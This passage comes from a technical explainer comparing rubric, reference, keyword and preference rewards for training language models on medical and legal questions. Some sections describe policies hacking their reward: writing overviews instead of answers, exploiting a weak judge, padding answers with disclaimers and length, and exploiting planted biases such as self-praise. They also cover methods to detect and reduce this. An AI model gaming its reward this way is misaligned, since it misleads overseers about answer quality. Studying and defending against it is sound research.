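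Matching the rubric judge on content is still a respectable result on expert questions for a program that only counts words. But none of the five benchmarks tests whether medical advice is safe, which is where a keyword reward would be most likely to fail. The keyword reward also saves only about six seconds on a two-minute step, although it avoids the judge's fees. Jiang and colleagues didn't include reference scoring, so the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues remain the more direct comparison between a rubric and the reference answer it came from.

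### Choosing between them

Final-answer matching is the natural choice when the expert's answer is short and how the model reaches it matters little. It may suit more medical questions than expected, since half of those in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset ask for a diagnosis. A probability reward suits these short answers when the developer has no reliable verifier. Ordered keywords are worth considering for longer answers if judging is too expensive and the main aim is to teach form and coverage, but not for advice where a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

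Reference scoring suits questions with full, carefully written answers that a good response should resemble. It works best with a judge capable enough in the subject to accept other correct answers, and a prompt that specifies which differences matter. It also suits developers whose experts keep revising their answers, because there is no rubric to update.

A rubric is more useful when the reference is brief and a stronger model can reliably fill in what it leaves out. It also helps when the judge is weak, or when the developer needs to see why a response lost points. Either method could be better for the bicarbonate question. Its reference is complete and includes the reasoning, which favours reference scoring, but a small judge might miss the difference between calculating 780 mEq and recommending it unless a criterion makes that difference explicit.

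Developers can settle such cases before training by scoring the same few hundred responses with both methods, using the same judge, and asking experts to rank a sample without seeing the scores. Reference scoring needs only a new prompt, so developers should pay to write and check 20,000 rubrics only if rubric scores match the experts' rankings more closely than reference scores do.

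## Would a preference reward model do as well?

A preference reward model is trained on comparisons between responses, so developers can build one without the expert answers that rubrics and reference scoring start from. It can also capture aspects of quality that are hard to write down, and it takes little compute to run.

### Learning from comparisons

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns one number instead of predicting the next word. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the numbers for two responses, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that someone prefers the first:

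P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the actual choice. Suppose two responses answer the bicarbonate question, and a physician prefers response B, which recommends the safe dose, to response A, which presents a neat calculation of 780 mEq. A partly trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at −0.3. The formula assigns the physician's choice a probability of 0.18, so the loss is 1.70. If training raises B's score to 1.2 and lowers A's to −0.3, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

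*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, points out that training a preference reward model determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a question changes none of the predicted preference probabilities. This shift doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

B recommends a safer dose but is also much shorter, so either difference could explain the physician's choice. The model can learn which one mattered only if other comparisons include long safe answers and short dangerous ones.

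With enough comparisons, though, a reward model can learn to reward qualities that are hard to write as checklist items. Suppose two responses meet all seven bicarbonate criteria. One opens with the dose and explains it in four sentences. The other spends a page on acid–base chemistry in a faintly scolding tone and gives the dose near the end. Both get full marks under the rubric, but a doctor with a sick patient would immediately choose the first. A developer could add a criterion about putting the dose first, but how much explanation is too much depends on the rest of the answer. The reward model can also learn trade-offs from comparisons, such as how much a good calculation should count against a bad dose, without anyone setting weights.

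### Shortcuts in the data

A developer who already has expert answers can reduce labelling by treating each one as the preferred response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one, but a model can then tell the two apart by style. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes this failure in models that answer questions about medical images. The expert answers are often shorter and more structured than the model's, while the clinically important difference may be a single word, such as "left" instead of "right". In the paper's experiments with DPO, the model became good at separating preferred from rejected answers, but its medical accuracy stayed low.

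The bicarbonate rubric avoids this problem because none of its criteria concerns style. Rubrics can still have the problem if developers refine them with the same kind of label. This may have happened when Li, Jin and colleagues tuned their criteria to rank human-written sections above a model's.

Length is a problem for both methods. People often choose the more detailed of two answers, so reward models commonly favour long responses, a bias that *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also notes. Policies trained on rubrics tend to write longer answers as well. Formatting should affect a rubric score only when a criterion mentions it or it influences the judge's verdict.

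### Checklists written from instructions

The best-known comparison with reward models appeared in July 2025, the same month as the first version of Gunjal and colleagues' paper. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real user requests in three steps:

1. Four small Qwen2.5 models answered each of 130,000 requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the answers, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned them into yes-or-no requirements with weights from 0 to 100.
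2. The policy wrote two responses to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both on every requirement from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times and taking the average. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as the number of commas, the researchers averaged its result with the judge's score.
3. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement and used DPO to make the higher-scoring response more likely.

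For comparison, they used two highly rated reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the smaller ArmoRM, to choose the better response in each pair. They also tried the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test explicit requirements, and the last two test general requests.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | ArenaHard, style-corrected | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
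|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. Checklists were the only source that improved all five scores, and they did best on all three tests of explicit requirements. Skywork did best on both tests of general requests, where overall impressions matter more. Longer answers inflated the gains from both Skywork and the checklists. Without the length correction, Skywork gained 11.3 points on AlpacaEval instead of 5.3, and the checklists gained 2.7 instead of 0.9.

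Skywork gave two correct sentences using the word "dense" scores of 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. In GRPO, an arbitrary gap like Skywork's could cause a full-sized update. The judge without a checklist had the opposite fault, giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled one.

Checklists were also open to reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

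A model writes these checklists from the instructions, without an expert's answer. For the bicarbonate question, such a checklist might check whether the response gives an amount for the first four hours and uses the patient's weight. A response recommending all 780 mEq would pass unless the model happened to include an item that ruled it out. All five benchmarks are also general, so the study is weak evidence about medicine or law.

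The study also found that a reward's accuracy in choosing between two finished responses is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. On the difficult chat pairs of RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork was correct 89.9% of the time and the checklist method 80.7%. On reasoning pairs, the figures were 98.1% and 88.5%. Yet the policy trained on Skywork's choices followed instructions less well than the one trained with the checklist method.

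### Accuracy on pairs of responses

That finding bears on the strongest result for rubrics over reward models, which comes from *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The method, developed at Alibaba and first released in February 2026, starts from a general guideline for writing criteria. The researchers refined this guideline by searching for edits that improved agreement with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of responses. The judge reads two responses, lists how they differ, and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, according to which response is better and by how much, and a program takes the weighted average. In the benchmark tests, the judge compared each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two results agreed.

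With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks that measure how often a method picks the better of two responses. This was 5.1 points above the strongest open reward model that returns a single number. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, which covers chat, reasoning and safety; RM-Bench, which tests whether style hides small errors in content; JudgeBench; and the Chinese part of PPE.

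| Method | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 reward model, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Skywork-V2 reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Open Rubric System, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Open Rubric System, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |

The 5.1-point lead is that of a 235-billion-parameter judge over an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Jia and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which both methods use Qwen3-8B and the rubric system leads by 5.0 points. But the Llama-based reward model, which is about the same size, beats the small rubric judge on average. Both reward models also beat it on PPE, the benchmark closest to ordinary users' preferences. Most of the small judge's advantage comes from JudgeBench, where the better response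 is the one that reasons correctly.

Training a large policy with the rubric system instead of a reward model raised its average on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Almost three-quarters of this gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. A version of the rubric system that scored each response on its own averaged 69.4, so most of the improvement came from comparing responses. None of the five benchmarks is specifically about medicine or law.

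### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask which errors in a reward do the most damage. If training reaches the best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting, each response becomes more likely in proportion to e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The highest-scoring responses therefore dominate. Let u be a response's rank by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and q(u) its true rank. The trained policy's expected quality is

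∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

With β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives an expected quality of 0.90. A reward that reverses the order of the worst half of responses still gives 0.90, because the trained policy almost never produces those responses. Reversing the order of the best half lowers it to 0.60. This difference is large, though real rewards have less regular errors and training never quite reaches the theoretical optimum.

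To make rubrics better at distinguishing the best responses, the researchers collected responses from 16 strong models, scored them with the current rubric, and had GPT-4.1 compare the top two and revise the criteria. They repeated this for several rounds. In one case, two responses correctly diagnosed a clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, along with other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 of 27.

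Like preference learning, this procedure compares responses, but it doesn't give GPT-4.1 a label showing which one people prefer. The finished rubric scores each response separately. Choosing between two responses from a strong model was still difficult. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 40.3% of such pairs before refinement and 47.9% after, counting ties as errors.

The same work directly tests rubrics against reward models in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions. To build the reward models, they had GPT-4.1 choose one response from each pair and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its choices. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

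| Reward | HealthBench | Preferred to Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs written by the policy | 30.4 | 26.8% |
| Reward model, pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 22.4% |
| Reward model, both sets of pairs | 30.3 | 30.7% |
| Rubrics from the question alone | 30.0 | 21.7% |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of strong responses | 31.6 | 26.5% |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs from varied models | 35.1 | 34.4% |

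Ordinary rubrics did no better than a reward model on HealthBench and did worse in direct comparisons. Only refined rubrics did clearly better. HealthBench grades with a checklist, which favours rubric-trained policies, but the refined rubrics also won when GPT-4.1 gave its preferences without one. The refined rubrics benefited from more varied material, because they drew on 16 models and the reward models drew on at most two. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, labelled the preferences and judged the final comparisons, and no physician took part in any of these steps.

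Stronger responses improved the rubrics, but adding Gemini's stronger responses didn't help the reward model on HealthBench. A rubric can include one useful criterion from an excellent answer without rewarding its style, while a reward model trained on few pairs learns both. In longer medical and financial runs, though, policies trained on unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Refining the rubrics on several varied pairs delayed the decline.

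### Other results from medicine and law

Preferences can also supply the rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a preferred and a rejected response, have it write criteria that explain the preference, and keep only the rubrics that reproduce that preference. They then train one 8-billion-parameter model to write such rubrics and another to judge with them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses preference pairs, but trains the rubric writer and the judge to improve together.

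On HealthBench, Liu and colleagues used DPO to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 21.6 to 23.8 with preferred responses selected using rubrics, and to 22.5 with responses selected using ArmoRM. The 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The medical preferences used to create the rubrics also came from two general reward models, so the criteria may only describe what those models already score highly.

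In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) finds that general language models used as judges choose the better response far more reliably than most fine-tuned reward models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored nearly 87. It suggests that high-quality legal comparisons are scarce and that preferences from general conversation hardly transfer to law. Models specialised in law didn't reliably make good reward models. These results favour capable judges over reward models, but they don't measure what a rubric adds.

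### Ranking responses under a rubric

A rubric can also guide a comparison between the policy's own responses. *RankBuffer* (2026), released in September, describes a method that keeps a short list of earlier responses to each question, ordered from worst to best. The judge reads the rubric and this list and decides where each new response belongs. If several land in the same gap, it ranks them against one another. The reward depends only on the final order:

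r = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of responses and q is a response's position, counting up from 0 for the worst. With eight responses, the rewards run from −1 to 1 in equal steps. Some of the new responses join the list, so the best responses in it get better as the policy improves.

Qwen3-8B, trained with RankBuffer on 1,000 general requests with three to five criteria each, averaged 57.3 on four chat and writing benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best method that scored responses separately. More than half of that gain came from AlpacaEval. The same model served as judge in training and in all four tests. RankBuffer nearly matched the strongest earlier ranking method while using less than half as many judge tokens. It needed about 37,000 judge calls, compared with 32,000 for scoring each response once, but each placement also requires reading the stored responses.

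RankBuffer keeps the relative judgment from preference learning and needs no trained reward model, but it discards the size of differences between responses. If all eight responses recommend 780 mEq and differ only in polish, the most polished still gets a reward of 1 and is strongly reinforced. A rubric that gave all eight the same score would leave the policy unchanged. In *Open Rubric System*, the judge compares each response with one drawn at random from the group, so the reward also depends on the draw. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this dependence on the pair the typical risk of comparative rewards.

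*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, uses comparisons more sparingly. It scores each criterion as 1 if the response covers it correctly, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the response gets it wrong. A judge compares responses only when all eight responses to a question have exactly the same final reward. The judge compares them in four pairs, and the winner of each pair gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, provided that the judge makes the same choice when the pair is presented in the opposite order. The judge may also consider clear medical errors outside the rubric, so it could reject a bicarbonate answer that meets every criterion but adds a dangerous drug.

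Breaking ties in this way raised Qwen3-4B's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 36.4 to 39.0. Its average over six medical benchmarks rose by only 0.25 points. Its IFEval score rose from 44.4 to 74.7, a surprisingly large gain for a tie-breaker. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences probably come from variation between runs.

### Data, cost and unfamiliar questions

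A developer who already has expert answers can generate rubrics from them without collecting more labels, but training a reward model requires new comparisons. The Skywork-V2 reward models in Jia and colleagues' tests were trained on 26 million pairs. The medical reward models of Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 to 10,000, which may be too few to show how well the method can work. An expert can compare two answers faster than write one, but each comparison records only which answer the expert preferred. The comparisons also become outdated as the policy changes, and collecting new ones during training is slow and expensive.

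Reward models take much less compute to run, since they return a number without writing any text. Viswanathan and colleagues spent about four days on eight H100 processors grading responses against checklists, but only about three hours training each policy. Using five scores per requirement instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. Jia and colleagues ran their judge on 128 processors, and scoring still took 45% of each training step.

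Experts can also correct a rubric more easily than a reward model. If a reward model favours the wrong dose, a physician can only supply more comparisons and hope that retraining fixes it. This advantage is weaker in *Open Rubric System*, where the judge writes new criteria for every pair. An expert can edit the general guideline but can't approve the criteria before training.

A reward model scores answers to unfamiliar questions using only what it learned from its training comparisons, without an expert's answer to draw on. The legal results suggest that this often isn't enough. Medical images are difficult for both reward models and judges, which agree only moderately with clinicians in *Med-RewardBench* (2025).

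An instance-specific rubric covers only one question, while a reward model can score responses to any question, including the many that no expert has answered. Developers can try to combine the two by training a reward model on rubric scores, as some have done in law. The accuracy of its scores on new questions would still depend on how similar those questions are to its training questions.

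## Checking that a higher score means better answers

The average reward will probably rise during training, whichever reward a developer chooses. The rise may come from better answers, from the judge's mistakes, or from answers that meet the criteria but are worse in ways no criterion covers. To tell these apart, developers need measurements that aren't used in the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried three checks on the training runs from which they drew their examples of false credit. In both medicine and science, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B.

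### Rescoring with stronger judges

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The training judge scored the answers, and so did the panel of three frontier models used earlier as the reference for comparing judges. All used the same criteria and weights, so any difference in score came from the judges.

To see what the policy had just learned, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. They call the following share the exploitation rate:

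rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge credits an answer about bicarbonate at step 100 for the formula and the patient's values. At step 125 it also credits the safe dose (weight 5), the reason for partial correction (4) and the severity of the deficit (2). All three panel members reject the reason, so the rate is 4/11, or 36% of the newly credited weight. Only two reject the severity, so it doesn't count as rejected, and the measure probably understates the problem.

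With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate for larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

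The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. If the judge gives 30 new false credits at every checkpoint while new correct credits fall from 47 to 16, the rate climbs from 39% to 65% only because real improvement has slowed. Developers should track the number of false credits as well as their share.

HealthBench, with its own judge and criteria, provides a separate check. The table shows the medical runs, with scores as percentages.

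| Step | Panel score, weak training judge | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 1.5 points, about a fifth of its gain, while its score from the training judge kept rising. The drop was small, and the policy still finished well above its starting level. But chance is a less likely explanation because the policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350. Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions. The model's reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, even when the training judge was the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

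### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. If the policy has learned what the rubrics ask for, it should write much the same answer whether or not the rubric is in its prompt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put each question's rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers.
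2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigns to each answer, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
3. Subtract the first number from the second and average over all answers and questions.

In symbols, with ℓ for the average log-probability per token,

Δ = mean of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

The gap, Δ, is normally negative because the rubric makes these answers more likely. Suppose their average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, so Δ is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.75 and leaves the other unchanged, Δ moves to −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

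Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that mostly rise together will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, the training score instead peaked at the end of the run. Stopping at the best point improved the panel score only a little, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best panel score, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13 below it.

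The gap would also close if the target itself got worse. To check this, the panel scored answers written with the rubric in the prompt, and in medicine their average score stayed between 75% and 83%. Even the untrained policy scored 75% with the rubric, about twice the best score a trained policy reached without it. Before training, the model could already write most of what the criteria required when told what to include.

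The panel score and the gap are both measured against the rubric, so neither can reveal a fault in it. A policy that learns to follow a bad rubric will look successful on both.

### Asking judges who see no rubric

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained policy and the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. When judging without the rubric, the panel rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, and saw each pair in both orders.

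The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
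| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the untrained policy. The overall rating fell in all four training runs, but it fell less with the stronger training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The reversal was much milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and safety was almost unchanged. Of the pairs where both kinds of judge had a preference, the rubric-guided judges favoured the trained policy and the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained one in 33%, compared with 70% on the first set of questions. The trained policy's answers were also much shorter on HealthBench questions, at about 3,400 characters compared with 5,800.

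### Criteria that reward adding something

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves caused the reversal, because presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the rubrics' weight and absence-based criteria only 8.6%. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria into narrower categories. The table shows how often answers met the criteria in each category before and after training with the strong judge. Only the last two categories are absence-based.

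| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

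The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer without knowing much medicine. The only decline was in avoiding forbidden content.

The bicarbonate rubric is just as one-sided. A response can avoid even the rubric's one pitfall, omitting the risks of overcorrection, by adding a warning. An answer could meet all seven criteria, recommend a dangerous dose of potassium, and still get full marks. Experts can easily list what a good answer should contain, but no list could cover every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add.

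During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more false claims. To measure how these changes were related, the researchers compared answers to the same question across checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't distort the result. Meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with greater length (0.53), more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20).

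But the correlation with the share of claims that were false was practically zero, so the answers probably contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. This also affects the rubric-free ratings, because the judges' prompt defines factual correctness by the number of errors. An answer three times as long with the same error rate gets a lower mark. Counting errors may be the right standard for patients, since one wrong dose can harm them however many true statements surround it, but a lower mark doesn't show that the policy's knowledge got worse.

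All of this evidence is correlational. Length, claims and criteria met all rise during training, so anything else that changed during training would correlate with them too. A direct test would train the same policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but didn't do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, since shortening the answers barely helped. Rubric rewards commonly produce longer answers, but not always. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers shrank from 683 tokens to 425 with human-written rubrics and 364 with the paper's own method.

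### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

Without a rubric, judges can favor answers for their length or formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured these biases in five older models using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The length bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the five models also strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose, while two human readers preferred them only slightly.

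Most of these biases would favour a long, heavily formatted answer, so they can't easily explain why the panel preferred the untrained policy. The panel's instructions are a more likely source of bias. Conciseness is one of the five qualities, and the panel is told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a reasonable view of good medical advice, but it makes the panel more likely to prefer the untrained policy.

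The choice of judge can matter even more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares an untrained Qwen3-4B to versions trained with a weighted sum, using judges that were given no rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

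The medical result agrees with the one from Mahmoud's team, and both judges preferred the trained model's writing. In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions, and only experts reading the answers could tell which was right. A test with fixed answers can help because it needs no judge. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6.

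### Correcting a score for length

Developers can also check how much of a gain depends on longer answers without running any more models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the correction that researchers use for two versions of HealthBench:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant c is 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard and 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100 on Hard and 2.9 on Professional. With this length correction, KMed-31B scores 25 on Hard and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41. The reported average lengths imply that KMed-31B would lead by about 42 to 39 without it.

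The HealthBench score of the policy that Mahmoud's team trained with the strong judge rose from 21.2 to 30.8, while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. After the length correction, the score still rises from 21.0 to 26.6 with the smaller constant, but falls from 20.7 to 19.5 with the larger one. Neither constant was set for the full benchmark, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that whether the policy appears to improve can depend on the size of the length penalty.

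### Hiding criteria during training

Once these checks reveal a problem, developers can change the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on the steps when that criterion counts. For a hidden share *f*, the method works as follows:

1. The judge scores every response on the full rubric, as usual.
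2. The training code randomly removes a share *f* of the criteria but keeps at least three. It removes the same ones for every response in the group, so that GRPO can still compare them.
3. The reward is the usual weighted-sum score on the remaining criteria.
4. The next step uses a new random selection.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding criteria doesn't change the average direction of the update. It only adds noise. If criterion *k* contributes dₖ to a response's lead over the group average, the variance of that noise is approximately

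f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

With *f* at 0.5, a lead of 1 has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.025 if it is spread evenly over ten. The noise should therefore slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. It would also slow the learning of a single vital criterion, such as the bicarbonate dose.

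Researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the models' answers to questions from outside RubricHub, taken from HealthBench Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science). Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

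The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus the stronger judge's.

| Policy and field | Stronger judge: no dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Gap: no dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
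| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

The science results are fairly convincing, especially for the 8B model, where hiding half the criteria reduced the gap by 7.7 points. Even with this dropout, the stronger judge's score for that model's answers still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it.

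The medical gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues ran one set-up twice, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria hidden. The first run averaged 26.2, but the second averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.7. Tyagi and colleagues' reweighting scored even lower, at 27.0.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tested the method independently in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, training Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Dropout raised late-training scores by 1.6 to 1.8 points on HealthBench and 1.9 to 2.2 on ResearchQA. These gains are modest, but the method adds no judge calls and takes about one line of code.

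Both teams used RubricHub's long rubrics. If a rubric had only the seven bicarbonate criteria, hiding half of them would remove the safe dose from the reward on about half of the training steps, so developers with short rubrics should probably exempt safety-critical criteria from dropout. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar point about remedies applied during training and proposes repairing the rubrics beforehand.

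### Giving each kind of criterion an equal say

Xia and colleagues also found that, on chat questions, the total score rose throughout training while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. To address this, they sort the criteria into broad categories, such as factual reliability and communication style. They calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each category and average these with equal weight, so a category with two criteria counts as much as one with twenty.

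Suppose a group contains two bicarbonate answers with a good calculation and a dangerous dose, and two with a safe dose and no calculation. If calculation and dosing are separate categories, each answer gets +1 in one and −1 in the other, so its average is zero. The policy no longer moves towards the dangerous dose, but it doesn't move towards the safe one either.

This method raised late-training scores by 3.6 points on ResearchQA and by 1.9 points on HealthBench, where the gain was about the same as with dropout. It may have helped least on HealthBench because the medical rubrics were the most evenly balanced across categories. It can't correct for a category that the rubric omits.

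### Planting a known bias

Researchers usually can't say exactly when a policy began to exploit a judge, because they don't know all the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant one deliberately. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

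r = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A response that scores 0.4 on the rubric but praises itself gets 0.9 and beats a plain response that scores 0.8. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the bonus begins to drive the reward.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following questions and on HealthBench, with one of four planted biases in each run. The biases favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

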